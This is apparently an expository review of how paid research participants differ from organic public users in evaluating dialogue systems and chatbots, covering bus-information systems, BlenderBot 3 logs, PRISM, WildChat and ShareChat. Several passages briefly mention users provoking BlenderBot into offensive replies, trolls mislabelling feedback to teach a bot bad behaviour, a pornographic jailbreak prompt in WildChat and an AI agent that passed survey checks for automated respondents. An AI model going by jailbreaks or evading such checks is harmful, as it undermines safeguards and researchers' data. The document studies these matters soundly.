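| SYS1, control | 3.3% | 5.5% | 26.3% |
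| SYS1, live | 18.5% | 13.9% | 7.3% |
| SYS3, control | 1.3% | 0% | 9.3% |
| SYS3, live | 14.0% | 17.9% | 3.5% |
| SYS4, control | 9.6% | 0% | 15.7% |
| SYS4, live | 11.0% | 11.0% | 6.0% |

With real callers, SYS3 more often gave no answer or wrongly said there was no bus, and these two failures account for its whole decline. Some calls without an answer may not have been the system's fault, since people also hang up when their bus arrives.

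All three systems gave wrong bus times less often to the public than to the researchers. Local knowledge may explain some of this, since a rider will probably notice when the system repeats the wrong street name, while a researcher abroad may not. The judges' task may also have differed. In the control test, they could compare the answer with the assigned trip, but in the live test nobody had written down what the caller wanted, so the judges may have marked some wrong answers as right.

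The results for SYS1 also show how much Ai and colleagues' comparison could have depended on their definition of completion. If every call that reached an answer counts as complete, right or wrong, as in their study, SYS1 completed 96.7% of control calls and 81.5% of live ones. That gap of about 15 points is close to the 13.7 they found between students and the public. If only correct answers count, the gap shrinks to 4.6 points, which could easily be chance. The recruited callers were more likely to get an answer, but a larger share of the answers they got were wrong.

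### Why SYS3 lost its lead

Black and colleagues identified speech recognition as the main cause. In the control test, SYS3 and SYS4 had almost the same word error rate, and SYS3 succeeded more often. With the public, SYS3's error rate rose by 14.6 points and SYS4's by 8.2. All three systems made more recognition errors with the public, which supports Ai and colleagues' decision not to trust the automatic measures that had shown no difference.

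A recogniser's errors depend partly on what the system asks. SYS4 asked for one piece of information at a time and recognised only answers to that question and a few general commands. Callers to SYS3 could give any information at any point, so it had to allow for many more possible sentences. Black and colleagues suggested that SYS4's narrower questions helped it with the public, while the researchers may have spoken much the same way whatever the system asked.

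An earlier experiment on the public line lends this some support. Raux and colleagues asked about 1,000 callers one of three opening questions. When the system asked "What can I do for you?", first answers averaged 2.8 seconds, and the system failed to understand 52.9% of them. When it asked for a bus number or departure place, answers averaged 1.7 seconds, and it failed to understand 32.2%. Yet the completion rates, 51.5% and 54.9%, did not differ significantly. The system switched to the narrower question after two failures, which may be why many of the calls still succeeded. Starting with an open question is therefore not enough to explain a fall as large as SYS3's.

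SYS4 may also have suited what real callers wanted. It began by asking for a bus route, and most public callers in 2007 had opened their calls with one. Thomson and colleagues list 16 kinds of information that SYS3 kept track of, including the departure point, destination and hour, but not a route number. They describe the system as it was for the control test and may have changed it afterwards. If they didn't, many riders would have opened with a route number, which SYS3 had no direct way to use. Black and colleagues do not consider this explanation, which would need checking against the recordings.

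SYS4 next asked for the two stops, and then asked whether the caller wanted the next few buses, which let most people skip the questions about date and time. In the control test, every trip included a departure or arrival time, so callers had to give one more piece of information than most of the public did.

The competition could not show how much each of these differences contributed. Noise and unexpected requests both raise the error rate, and an impatient caller may hang up after errors that a researcher would tolerate. Calls to SYS3 also had to cross the Atlantic, and the organisers suspected that some never got through. Recruiting Pittsburgh riders to call from a quiet room about assigned trips would have separated the effect of local knowledge from that of noise. Asking them to call about their own journeys instead would have shown the effect of the scenarios. Neither Ai and colleagues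 nor the competition's organisers tried these combinations.

AT&T's winning system also had trouble with real callers. It kept a list of possible answers and estimated the probability of each, rather than relying on the recogniser's best guess. This method had reduced the effect of recognition errors in laboratory studies. *An Empirical Evaluation of a Statistical Dialog System in Public Use* (Williams, 2011) reports that with public callers it raised accuracy from 50.6% to 52.6% for bus routes and from 71.7% to 80.3% for dates, but lowered it from 59.3% to 55.7% for places and from 51.0% to 40.1% for times.

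Programming errors caused part of the damage, and a wrong assumption about what people would ask for caused another part. The system began each call with an estimate of how likely the caller was to ask for each place, based on the number of bus stops there. Downtown had 17 stops and the airport only one, so the system treated the airport as very unlikely, although many callers wanted to go there. AT&T could have used records of earlier calls, but had chosen to test whether it could manage without them. The control test could not have shown how often real callers would ask for the airport, because the organisers had decided how many of the test's callers would do so.

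## BlenderBot 3 and its public users

Meta opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to the US public on 5 August 2022, almost four months before ChatGPT appeared. It had trained the bot partly on conversations bought from crowdworkers. Meta argued in its launch announcement, *BlenderBot 3* (Meta AI, 2022), that researchers couldn't predict or simulate every conversation and so needed to see the bot in public use. Unlike callers to the Pittsburgh line, who needed a bus, many visitors had no particular task, and some wanted to see if they could get the bot to write something offensive. Visitors had to be adults and had to agree not to provoke offensive statements on purpose. Three days after the launch, Hearing (2022), in *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot*, reported the bot's antisemitic remarks and its confusion over whether Joe Biden was president.

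Meta later published the logs. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months. The conversations are organic, but users knew that Meta might release them and could use a checkbox to exclude a conversation, so some of the most private or embarrassing ones are probably missing.

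### Standard and adversarial conversations

Xu and colleagues separated ordinary users from hostile ones with the bot's safety classifier, a program that flags unsafe messages. They classed a conversation as adversarial if the classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, and as standard otherwise. The adversarial label covers both people testing the bot's limits and people who were just abusive. They acknowledged that the 5% threshold was fairly arbitrary and also gave results for 2% and 1%. Three crowdworkers judged the quality of each of about 13,000 messages, and the majority decided.

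| Cut | Adversarial conversations | Users' messages rated good (standard / adversarial) | Bot's replies rated inappropriate (standard / adversarial) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 5% flagged | 60,128 (26%) | 75.4% / 45.5% | 0.59% / 2.4% |
| Over 2% flagged | 94,513 (42%) | 79.6% / 52.5% | 0.3% / 1.9% |
| Over 1% flagged | 106,908 (47%) | 80.7% / 55.2% | 0.3% / 1.8% |

At the 1% cut, one flagged message classifies any conversation of fewer than 100 messages as adversarial, so someone who chats pleasantly for an hour and swears once is grouped with the trolls. Longer conversations have more chances to include a flagged message, so the lower cuts partly sort conversations by length. At the 1% cut, adversarial conversations averaged 31 messages and standard ones 16, compared with 25 and 22 at the 5% cut.

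The classifier also performed poorly on these users' conversations. Its developers had trained it on older datasets, most of them written by crowdworkers. It scored between 80 and 94 out of 100 on those datasets but only 51 on the BlenderBot logs, using a measure that drops when a classifier misses unsafe messages or flags safe ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the classifier had blocked the unsafe replies it could recognise during the deployment, and the logs contain the ones it missed. After Xu and colleagues retrained it with labelled messages from the logs, it scored 98 on the logs.

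Users behaved very differently in the two groups, even though the split was crude. At the 5% cut, crowdworkers judged 23.0% of users' messages inappropriate in adversarial conversations, compared with 4.8% in standard ones. Over the whole set, they rated 83.1% of the bot's messages good, but only 66.3% of the users'.

### How the mix of users changes a safety estimate

Overall, crowdworkers judged 1.1% of the bot's replies inappropriate. This prevalence depends on $a$, the share of replies that come from adversarial conversations:

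$$p = 0.59\%\,(1-a) + 2.4\%\,a$$

In the logs, adversarial conversations held 29% of the replies ($a$ = 29%) and about 62% of the inappropriate ones. This value of $a$ gives an overall rate of 1.1% inappropriate replies. For the same bot, the rate would have been about 0.7% with an $a$ of 5%, and about 1.5% with an $a$ of 50%.

These figures are rough because the 1.1% represents about 70 replies and the formula assumes that a different crowd of hostile users would provoke the bot just as successfully. The estimate also depends on how the data is split. A researcher predicting how BlenderBot would behave with a well-mannered public could use 0.59% from the first row of the table or 0.3% from the second.

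The mix of conversations did change after the launch. Meta had earlier brought in a small group of users through advertisements, and Xu and colleagues recall far fewer adversarial conversations among them and much less talk of divisive politics or of Meta itself. They think news coverage and social media posts affected who came later and what they talked about. They give no figures for the earlier group, but both groups were organic users, so a company that had measured organic use in July could still have been wrong about use in August.

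Hostile users are still organic users, since they came for their own reasons, and any public chatbot will attract some. Public logs of later chatbots also contain toxic messages. Meta needed to include these people to predict how many offensive replies its bot would produce, but the standard conversations are a better guide to what an ordinary chat is like. A paid study could estimate the rate of offensive replies for each group by asking some participants to chat normally and others to attack the bot, but the researchers would have to guess $a$, the share of users who are hostile.

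*The HCI Aspects of Public Deployment of Research Chatbots* (Behrooz, Ngan and colleagues, 2023) describes a Meta study of the same bot that paid 40 people $100 each for a 90-minute session. Participants chatted with the bot for 10 to 20 minutes, thinking aloud while researchers observed, and then answered questions. The median rating for offensiveness was 1 out of 5, which is consistent with the public logs. If each participant received 12 replies, the average in the public conversations, the standard rate of 0.59% would produce about three inappropriate replies in the whole study, too few to change the median among 40 people.

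### When users and crowdworkers disagree

BlenderBot's users could give any reply a thumbs up or down, and choose a reason for a thumbs down. They flagged about 0.1% of replies as inappropriate, a tenth of the crowdworkers' rate. This is probably mainly because users reacted in any way to fewer than one reply in twenty. One paid participant told Behrooz and colleagues about being too absorbed in a chat to evaluate it until afterwards. The 0.11% flag rate that Meta AI reported three days after the launch was therefore a poor measure of how many replies were offensive.

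Users' flags also did not reflect the difference between standard and adversarial conversations. Users marked 0.099% of replies as inappropriate in standard conversations and 0.104% in adversarial ones, although crowdworkers found four times as many inappropriate replies in the adversarial ones. Someone who deliberately provokes a bot into an insult has little reason to report it.

Xu and colleagues then had crowdworkers rate replies that users had already reacted to.

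| User's reaction to the reply | Share that crowdworkers rated good |
|---|---|
| Thumbs up | 89.7% |
| None | 82.5% |
| Thumbs down: other reason | 70.5% |
| Thumbs down: nonsensical | 53.2% |
| Thumbs down: inappropriate | 45.8% |
| Thumbs down: off topic | 38.4% |

Crowdworkers saw nothing wrong with almost half of the replies that users had flagged as inappropriate. The flags still carry information, because if users had flagged replies at random, crowdworkers would have rated about 83% of them good.

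Trolling could account for some of this. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) considers the risk that malicious users will mislabel messages to teach a bot bad behaviour, and tests ways to filter them out. If trolls were behind most of the disputed flags, the flags should be much less reliable in adversarial conversations. Crowdworkers rated 50.0% of the flagged replies good in adversarial conversations and 44.0% in standard ones, and at the 1% cut the rates are nearly equal (45.6% and 46.1%). Trolls who wrote politely would escape the classifier, so these figures don't rule trolling out, but it is unlikely to be the main cause.

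Another possibility is that the crowdworkers lacked context. Suppose the bot asks a man what his wife is cooking tonight, and she has recently died. He flags the message, but a crowdworker sees a friendly question. BlenderBot also stored memories of its users, and Meta removed identifying details before crowdworkers read the conversations, so they may have missed some of what the user and the bot had said to each other.

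Or the two groups may have had different standards. Users who bother to flag a message may be more easily offended than most, and taking the majority view of three crowdworkers hides cases where one of them agreed with the user. The two groups disagreed even more about nonsensical replies, where a user's private circumstances should matter less, which suggests that much of the disagreement isn't specific to offence. Xu and colleagues took this as a sign that conversations are hard to judge. Nobody can tell from the ratings how much of the disagreement is due to context and how much to standards. To find out, researchers would have to ask users why they flagged the messages.

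Until someone does, it would be a mistake to assume that the crowdworkers are right and the users are wrong. Crowdworkers can judge whether a typical reader would object to a reply, but the man whose wife died knows better than they do whether it was a good thing to say to him.

### Training BlenderBot 3x on the logs

Xu and colleagues used the logs to train a new version, BlenderBot 3x. They first built a second classifier to predict whether people would rate a message good or bad. It was right 80.7% of the time when trained only on users' thumbs up and down, and 88.8% of the time when trained on crowdworkers' ratings. Fewer than 2,000 of the crowdworkers' ratings improved its accuracy more than about 80,000 user reactions did. But crowdworkers had also supplied the correct answers for the test, which gave a classifier trained on their ratings an advantage.

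The classifier, now trained on both kinds of rating and on older safety datasets, labelled the bot's replies in the logs as good or bad. Further training made the good replies more likely and the bad ones less likely. For each word or part of a word in a bad reply, the method picked an alternative that was already likely under the model and trained the model towards it. The researchers did this three times. They also discarded replies labelled good from conversations with users who had written unsafe messages, because Ju and colleagues had found that trolls tend to troll repeatedly.

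To compare the two versions, Xu and colleagues took 213 logged conversations they deemed safe, had each version write a reply, and asked crowdworkers to rate the replies. They also put both versions online and collected users' reactions in 957 conversations.

| | Crowdworkers: BlenderBot 3 | Crowdworkers: 3x | Users: BlenderBot 3 | Users: 3x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, or thumbs up | 85.3% | 94.4% | 2.12% | 3.47% |
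| Inappropriate | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0.15% | 0.07% |
| Off topic | 3.2% | 1.0% | 0.67% | 0.30% |
| Nonsensical | 4.6% | 2.5% | 0.38% | 0.52% |
| Repetitive | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0.15% | 0.26% |

The rise from 85.3% to 94.4% is large, but crowdworkers' opinions shaped both the training and the test, so it mostly shows that the new version was better at producing replies that crowdworkers like. The users' reactions, which are a more independent check, also favored 3x overall. However, users complained more often of nonsense and repetition, while crowdworkers saw less of both. The users' complaints are too few to resolve this disagreement, since 0.07% and 0.15% each represent a handful of replies.

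The main test also left out unsafe conversations, where the original bot had done worst. An experiment with a much smaller version of BlenderBot suggests that the gains would not have carried over to those conversations without further training. Training on good and bad replies raised the smaller model's general quality, but in the most hostile conversations the retrained safety classifier rated only 59.8% of its replies safe, down from 64.2%. That share rose above 99% only after the researchers added examples of when to change the subject. The model then changed the subject too often in harmless conversations, so they also added examples of when not to.

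In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used the same logs to learn from users' responses instead of raters' judgments. They trained classifiers to predict how a user would respond, had a small BlenderBot write 20 candidate replies, and picked the one with the highest score. Choosing replies that would keep the user talking raised the share of controversial replies from 17% to 24.5%, and crowdworkers liked the results no better than the original bot's. Choosing replies likely to get a joyful response lowered that share from 17% to 8.5%, and crowdworkers preferred those replies to the original bot's. People answer an insult as readily as a good question, so even a real user's decision to continue is an ambiguous sign of quality.

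### Paid and unpaid players of a fantasy game

The BlenderBot logs include judgments from paid workers but no conversations with paid users, so they can't show how paid users differ from the public. Some of the same researchers had earlier compared the two groups in LIGHT, a text game in which people play characters in a medieval fantasy world. *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning* (Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues, 2020) compares conversations from 1,052 crowdworkers with those of 13,188 people who played for fun after seeing advertisements. Both groups played assigned characters, so the volunteers had a scenario too.

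Crowdworkers wrote 18.3 words per message and volunteers 11.9. The volunteers used "u" 28 times as often as the crowdworkers, "stab" 8.5 times as often and "hug" 3.7 times as often, while the crowdworkers were about twice as likely to mention farms and crops. A crowdworker assigned to play a peasant will discuss the harvest because playing the role is the job, while someone playing for fun wants a quest. Part of the difference may also arise because the volunteers were talking to a model, while the crowdworkers' dataset contains only human messages.

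The volunteers' messages were also better training data for a model that would talk to volunteers. Shuster and colleagues tested models on picking a player's real next message out of 20 options. A model trained on crowdworkers' conversations was right 80.63% of the time, compared with 83.59% for one trained on the same number of examples from volunteers. Each volunteer message cost about a fifth as much, since the only expense counted was advertising. Few volunteers seem to have tried to sabotage the game. Xu and colleagues later suggested that giving people a character to play, and a score for playing it well, had encouraged better behaviour than BlenderBot's open chat window did.

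Volunteers and crowdworkers also differed over which model was better. Volunteers were 3.2 percentage points less likely to play another round after talking to one of the larger models than after talking to a smaller one. Surprised by this, Shuster and colleagues asked crowdworkers to chat with one model of each size. The crowdworkers found fewer contradictions and other mistakes in the larger model and gave the two almost identical overall scores, 3.69 and 3.67. They also marked 5.3% of the larger model's messages as repetitive or boring, compared with 2.1% of the smaller one's. This is probably why volunteers were less willing to continue, but it barely affected the crowdworkers' scores. Crowdworkers had to complete six turns even if the conversation was dull, while volunteers could quit when they got bored.

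## The paid PRISM conversations beside public chat logs

Like BlenderBot's developers, OpenAI paid for some of its training data. Few people were sending instructions to its models when it built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, so it hired contractors to write some. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that contractors wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 prompts in the first stage of training. All the prompts in the last stage came from customers trying early versions on OpenAI's website. Only about 18% of customers' requests were for classification or question answering, which fill many academic training sets. More than half were for open-ended text or ideas.

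Anthropic relied more heavily on paid workers. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) told crowdworkers to ask a model for help in some conversations and to provoke it into harmful replies in others. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) lists only 143 contributors to Anthropic's dataset, whose prompts averaged 18.9 tokens (words or pieces of words).

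### Who took part in PRISM and what they had to do

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), set out to collect paid conversations from a much wider group. They expected people from different backgrounds to disagree about what makes a good answer, but earlier datasets recorded little about the raters. In November and December 2023 they recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through Prolific. They matched the UK and US participants to census figures for age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere they ran 33 national studies with separate quotas, so that countries with many Prolific workers wouldn't dominate the sample. The participants were still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

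All participants first took a survey about their background, their values and how an AI model should behave, and 1,396 of them went on to talk to the models. The task paid £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average, so a typical participant earned about £10.50.

A participant typed an opening message, received replies from up to four of 21 models, and rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect." The model with the highest rating continued the conversation, giving two replies at a time for the participant to rate. Participants had to send at least one more message, and Kirk and colleagues asked them to vary the length of their conversations between two and ten turns, where a turn is one message and the response to it. Conversations averaged 3.4 turns, and the number still going dropped steeply after the second. Kirk and colleagues told the models to keep their replies to 50 words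 or fewer, partly so that participants wouldn't tire of reading.

Before each conversation, participants picked one of three instructions. They were supposed to use each one twice, though some lost count or misunderstood.

| Instruction | Conversations | Topics that went with it |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided: talk about anything | 3,113 (38.9%) | Popular culture, recipes and cooking, travel |
| Values: talk about something important to you | 2,460 (30.7%) | Relationships, job searches, religion and spirituality |
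| Controversy: talk about something people around you disagree on | 2,438 (30.4%) | Gender and LGBTQ+ identity, the Israel–Palestine conflict, abortion |

Kirk and colleagues used software to group the opening messages by similarity. It put 70% of them into 22 topics and left the rest unsorted. The frequency of every topic except climate change depended significantly on the instruction. Topics also varied with participants' backgrounds, but less consistently. For example, older people asked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked more about abortion than people from any other region.

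The unguided conversations are the closest PRISM comes to organic use, but they look different from how the same people said they normally used language models. Participants who had used one before most often said they used it for research overviews (49%), professional work (37%), creative writing (31%) and programming help (27%). None of PRISM's 22 topics is programming or editing a text, and the nearest to professional work is looking for a job. Some such requests may be among the unsorted messages. Even so, people who use chatbots for work seem to have asked about recipes and holidays when a researcher paid them to talk about anything.

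One likely reason is that most participants had no report to finish or program to fix when the study began. Replies of 50 words would also have been little help with either. The unguided conversations came after a survey about values and alongside four other conversations about values and controversies, so participants could easily guess what interested the researchers, even when the instructions let them choose the topic.

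The instructions also affected how the models ranked. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, did well in conversations about controversies but not in unguided ones, and Anthropic's Claude 2 did the reverse. GPT-4 came ninth of the 21 models. Kirk and colleagues applied the same ranking method to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare models, and found that OpenAI's models did significantly better there than in PRISM. They suggest that the Arena's emphasis on coding and other tasks could explain this, as could differences in the people and their incentives. PRISM's participants also gave refusals lower scores, and models are more likely to refuse questions about abortion than questions about Python. But refusals, length, formatting and the other features of replies that Kirk and colleagues tested explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

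PRISM therefore can't establish which model the public would prefer overall. It supports the narrower conclusion that preferences between models depend on the topic, and deliberately over-representing controversial conversations strengthens the evidence for this.

### Whether the paid participants wrote their own messages

Kirk and colleagues discouraged participants from using a language model to write their answers, and they had reason to worry that some would. Earlier in 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West had hired 44 workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts. They estimated in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model, based on the text and the workers' keystrokes.

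Later work produced similar figures. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, by Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues, estimated that the rate of language model use on another summarising task was about 30%. Asking workers not to use a model and making it harder, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut the rate by about half. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025), by Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 34% of research participants said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended questions. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Westwood built an AI agent that took surveys by itself and passed 99.8% of the checks meant to catch inattentive or automated respondents. This shows that respondents could automate their answers, but it doesn't measure how many do.

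These rates probably overstate the problem for PRISM's conversations. Summarising a medical abstract is tedious, and pasting it into ChatGPT saves effort, whereas a one-line question about abortion is quicker to type than to get from a chatbot. Workers had more reason to use a chatbot for PRISM's survey, which asked them to describe their values in their own words. They would have even more reason in a study that gives them a detailed scenario and asks for long, personal messages. If they used a chatbot to write those messages, the researcher would be studying a conversation between two models.

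Organic logs contain automated text as well. Zheng and colleagues found two large groups of messages in LMSYS-Chat-1M that followed a fixed template, and suspected that someone had submitted them with a script.

### Where the public logs come from

Three collections of organic conversations are large enough to set beside PRISM, and researchers gathered each in a different way.

| | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat | ShareChat |
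|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000,000 | 1,039,785 | 142,808 |
| Period | April to August 2023 | April 2023 to May 2024 | April 2023 to October 2025 |
| Models or products | 25 models on one website | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude |
| Why people were there | To try and compare models for free | To use ChatGPT's models for free | To use the product for themselves |
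| How the conversation became public | Terms of use | Consent form and a second confirmation | The user created a public link |
| Mean turns | 2.0 | 2.5 | 4.6 |

LMSYS-Chat-1M includes conversations from Chatbot Arena and from a page for testing single models. Zheng and colleagues neither paid nor charged visitors, but kept them interested by making model comparison a game and publishing leaderboards. Many visitors therefore came to test a model, much as a paid expert would. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the conversations as evaluation sessions, with hostile and explicit prompts concentrated near the start.

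Visitors behaved very differently depending on the model. Zheng and colleagues counted how many conversations contained a user message that OpenAI's moderation software flagged as unsafe. From their counts, we calculate a share of 3.2% for Vicuna-13B, the site's default model, and 22.8% for the larger Vicuna-33B, mostly because of sexual content. Both were open models on the same site. Perhaps word spread that the larger one would write erotica, or a few people sent many requests. Either way, a researcher who took Vicuna-33B's logs as a sample of ordinary use would badly misjudge what ordinary users want.

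For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to OpenAI's models, with no account needed, in exchange for permission to publish the conversations. The offer probably appealed most to people who couldn't get ChatGPT in the usual way, wanted GPT-4 without a subscription, or preferred not to use their own account. About 30% of the data came from Russia, China and Hong Kong, where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT at the time. English made up 53% of WildChat's turns, compared with 78% in LMSYS-Chat-1M, while Chinese made up 13% and Russian 12%. WildChat is more varied in language than most collections, partly because it attracted people who couldn't use the official service.

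The number of languages reported for a chat log depends on how they are counted. Zheng and colleagues report 154 languages in LMSYS-Chat-1M, but Zhao and colleagues report 65 for the same dataset. For WildChat, Zhao and colleagues counted 68 languages, including only those that appeared in more than 100 user prompts. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports 101 languages in its own collection, with English well ahead and Japanese second. PRISM admitted only English speakers, so it can't show how people use chatbots in other languages.

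A small number of regular visitors also account for much of WildChat. *Show or Tell?* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2025) analyzed 211,414 opening messages from 18,964 users, after removing near-duplicates and simple factual questions. Of these users, 2,092 had used the service for over two weeks and started at least ten conversations, and they wrote 28% of the requests. Their first requests were mostly bare instructions, but by the twentieth they were adding much more background. PRISM's participants had six conversations each, in a single study and on an unfamiliar website, so they had little time to develop habits like these.

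For ShareChat, Yan and colleagues searched the Internet Archive, which saves copies of web pages, for conversations that users had made public with a chatbot's share button. A conversation could therefore be included only if someone thought it worth sharing and the archive had saved its link. People would rarely share a routine request, such as one to shorten an email.

### How much people write

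Zhao and colleagues compared the lengths of users' messages in WildChat with those in five other datasets. The table also includes ShareChat, which Yan and colleagues measured with the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens).

| Dataset | Who wrote the users' messages | Mean tokens | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | A language model | 20 | 15 |
| Open Assistant | Volunteers building a training set | 33 | 70 |
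| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Visitors to a comparison site | 70 | 143 |
| ShareGPT | ChatGPT users who shared conversations | 94 | 626 |
| Dolly | Employees of the company Databricks | 110 | 261 |
| ShareChat | Users of five chatbots who shared conversations | 135 | 1,821 |
| WildChat | Visitors to a free ChatGPT service | 296 | 1,609 |

The type of task and whether people paste in documents may affect message length as much as whether anyone asked them to write. WildChat's mean is nine times Open Assistant's, which might suggest that people write far more when they want something for themselves. But the employees who were asked to write Dolly's prompts averaged more than the LMSYS-Chat-1M users, whom nobody had asked to write.

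The standard deviations are also very large. A message can't have fewer than zero tokens, so a standard deviation more than five times the mean implies that a few very long messages pull the mean up. Suppose that 99 out of every 100 WildChat messages had 134 tokens and the hundredth had about 16,300. The mean would be 296 and the standard deviation 1,609, as in the table. The typical WildChat message would then be only slightly longer than Dolly's mean. Medians would show how much a typical user writes, since a few pasted reports or novels barely affect them.

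The number of turns has the same problem. Yan and colleagues emphasise ShareChat's mean of 4.6, but some conversations run to hundreds of turns, and the median is two for ChatGPT and Claude and one for the other three products. In WildChat, about 59% of conversations have only one turn. Single-turn conversations couldn't occur in PRISM because participants had to send at least two messages, which is partly why its mean of 3.4 turns is close to the organic figures.

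The replies differ even more, averaging 216 tokens in LMSYS-Chat-1M, 441 in WildChat and 1,115 in ShareChat, whereas PRISM limited its models to 50 words. A user who receives a page of advice has more to question, correct or misunderstand than one who receives two sentences. The limit makes PRISM a poor source for studying how people respond to long answers, regardless of who takes part.

### Toxic messages and the effect of being watched

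Kirk and colleagues put the rate of toxic content in PRISM at 0.06%, although they had asked participants to spend about a third of their conversations on controversial topics. OpenAI's moderation software flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat, about a hundred times that rate.

Sexual content accounts for most of that gap. The software classed 88.5% of WildChat's toxic user messages as sexual, and someone invited to discuss a controversy for a university study is unlikely to write erotica. The other toxic messages still make up about 0.7% of WildChat's user messages, more than ten times PRISM's rate. PRISM's participants had Prolific accounts to protect and had just answered the researchers' questions about their background and values. WildChat's visitors had no account, and some had come specifically to get around ChatGPT's restrictions. Zhao and colleagues found that 211 users sent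 one pornographic jailbreak prompt (a text designed to make a model ignore its rules) a total of 3,903 times.

These comparisons bear on an argument by Yan and colleagues that most datasets suffer from an observer effect. They say ShareChat reduces this bias because people were using an ordinary product and decided to share their conversations afterwards. *How to Do Things with Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) repeats the argument as a reason for using ShareChat.

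The argument is plausible as a claim about how people write. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a rash on Monday and decides on Wednesday to share the answer wasn't writing for an audience. But some people will have planned to share from the start, for example to show followers that they could trick Grok into an absurd answer. The shared logs also leave out conversations that people found too embarrassing to share.

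The unwatched conversations in ShareChat contain less objectionable material than the watched ones in WildChat, which suggests that being watched is not the main influence on these datasets. The moderation software flagged 2.9% of users' messages in ShareChat, under half of WildChat's rate, even though WildChat's users had agreed twice to the collection of their conversations. Yan and colleagues attribute ShareChat's low rate to self-selection, since people share conversations they consider appropriate or valuable, and acknowledge that their method exchanges one bias for another.

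Comparing these collections can't show how large the observer effect is, because they also differ in which people and conversations they selected. Observation may still have an effect. WildChat's visitors might have written even worse things without the consent form, and the form may have put off the people who would have changed their behaviour.

ShareChat's 2.9% isn't unusually low either. It is about the same as the 3.08% that Zhao and colleagues estimated for LMSYS-Chat-1M from only 1,000 examples. They found just 0.16% in ShareGPT, another collection of conversations that users chose to share. ShareChat's rate is about 18 times higher, so sharing alone doesn't determine the rate. The two collections differ in their products, dates and the places where people posted their links, and OpenAI has updated its moderation software over the years.

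A better test would compare the conversations a person shared with the ones the same person kept private. Donated histories, such as the 825,000 ChatGPT interactions from 300 users in *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), could allow this if they recorded which conversations users had shared.

### Comparing topics across the datasets

Topics are harder to compare than toxicity because each research group created its own categories. Zhao and colleagues ran a classifier on 1,000 sampled WildChat conversations and found that 61.9% of the English ones opened with a request for creative writing or writing help. Washington Post journalists sorted 458 WildChat queries themselves. Willison (2024), a programmer who spoke to them for the story, lists their results as 21% creative writing and roleplay, 18% homework help, 17% search and similar questions, 15% work and 7% coding. A student's request for an essay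 on *Macbeth* could count as writing in the first scheme and homework in the second. Both sets of figures describe the same collection, so the gap between 61.9% and 21% is not evidence that users differ.

Programming is one of the few categories that most schemes share, and the two analyses of WildChat nearly agree on it.

| Source | What was counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat, classifier | First messages in English, coding | 6.7% |
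| WildChat, journalists | 458 queries, coding | 7% |
| ShareChat | Users' messages, all technical help | 12.4% |
| ChatGPT, 2025 study | Messages, programming | 4.2% |
| ChatGPT, October 2026 data | Requests, coding help | 4.6% |
| Claude | Work-related conversations, programming | 33% |

LMSYS-Chat-1M has no comparable percentage, but Zheng and colleagues say most of its questions are about coding and software. They caution that this might not reflect real use, partly because of the scripted messages. People interested in comparing 25 language models in 2023 were also presumably more likely than most to write code.

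The figure for Claude comes from Entrepreneur's *Here’s How People Are Actually Using ChatGPT, According to OpenAI*, which compares it with ChatGPT's 4.2%. ChatGPT's figure is a share of all messages, while Claude's is a share of only the conversations about work. Programmers may well prefer Claude, but the comparison exaggerates the difference.

PRISM's topics can't be aligned with the other schemes in this way because they are subjects, such as abortion or pets, whereas most of the other schemes describe what the user wants done. A request to polish a speech about abortion would be "abortion" in PRISM and "writing" in those schemes. To compare the datasets fairly, someone would have to re-sort the original messages from all of them using one set of categories and one unit, either the message or the conversation.

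Even then, differences in date would complicate the comparison. Šekrst and Karlić compared 1,000 ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all from ShareChat. By 2025 people were less polite and 14.9 percentage points less likely to spell out what they wanted. Part of this may reflect a change in who shares conversations. But a researcher who compared PRISM's messages from 2023 with organic messages from 2025 could easily mistake a change over time for an effect of payment.

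### What the companies report

Companies can sample their own records, so their data doesn't depend on who visits a research site or shares a link. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, used an automated system to classify a representative sample of conversations from ChatGPT's consumer product. Messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of the total. Practical guidance, such as tutoring and how-to advice, made up 28.3% of messages, writing 28.1% and seeking information 21.3%.

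Yan and colleagues used categories with the same names for ShareChat, so their results are the closest match available. They classified 8.4% of messages as practical guidance, 10.1% as writing and 39.6% as seeking information. Shared conversations seem to contain far more questions of fact and far less everyday help. That fits the idea that people share an interesting answer more readily than a corrected cover letter, but other differences contribute. ShareChat's figures are averaged over five products, one of which, Perplexity, is a search engine. Yan and colleagues also used a much weaker model to sort the messages, and it labeled 19% of them "other" or "unknown."

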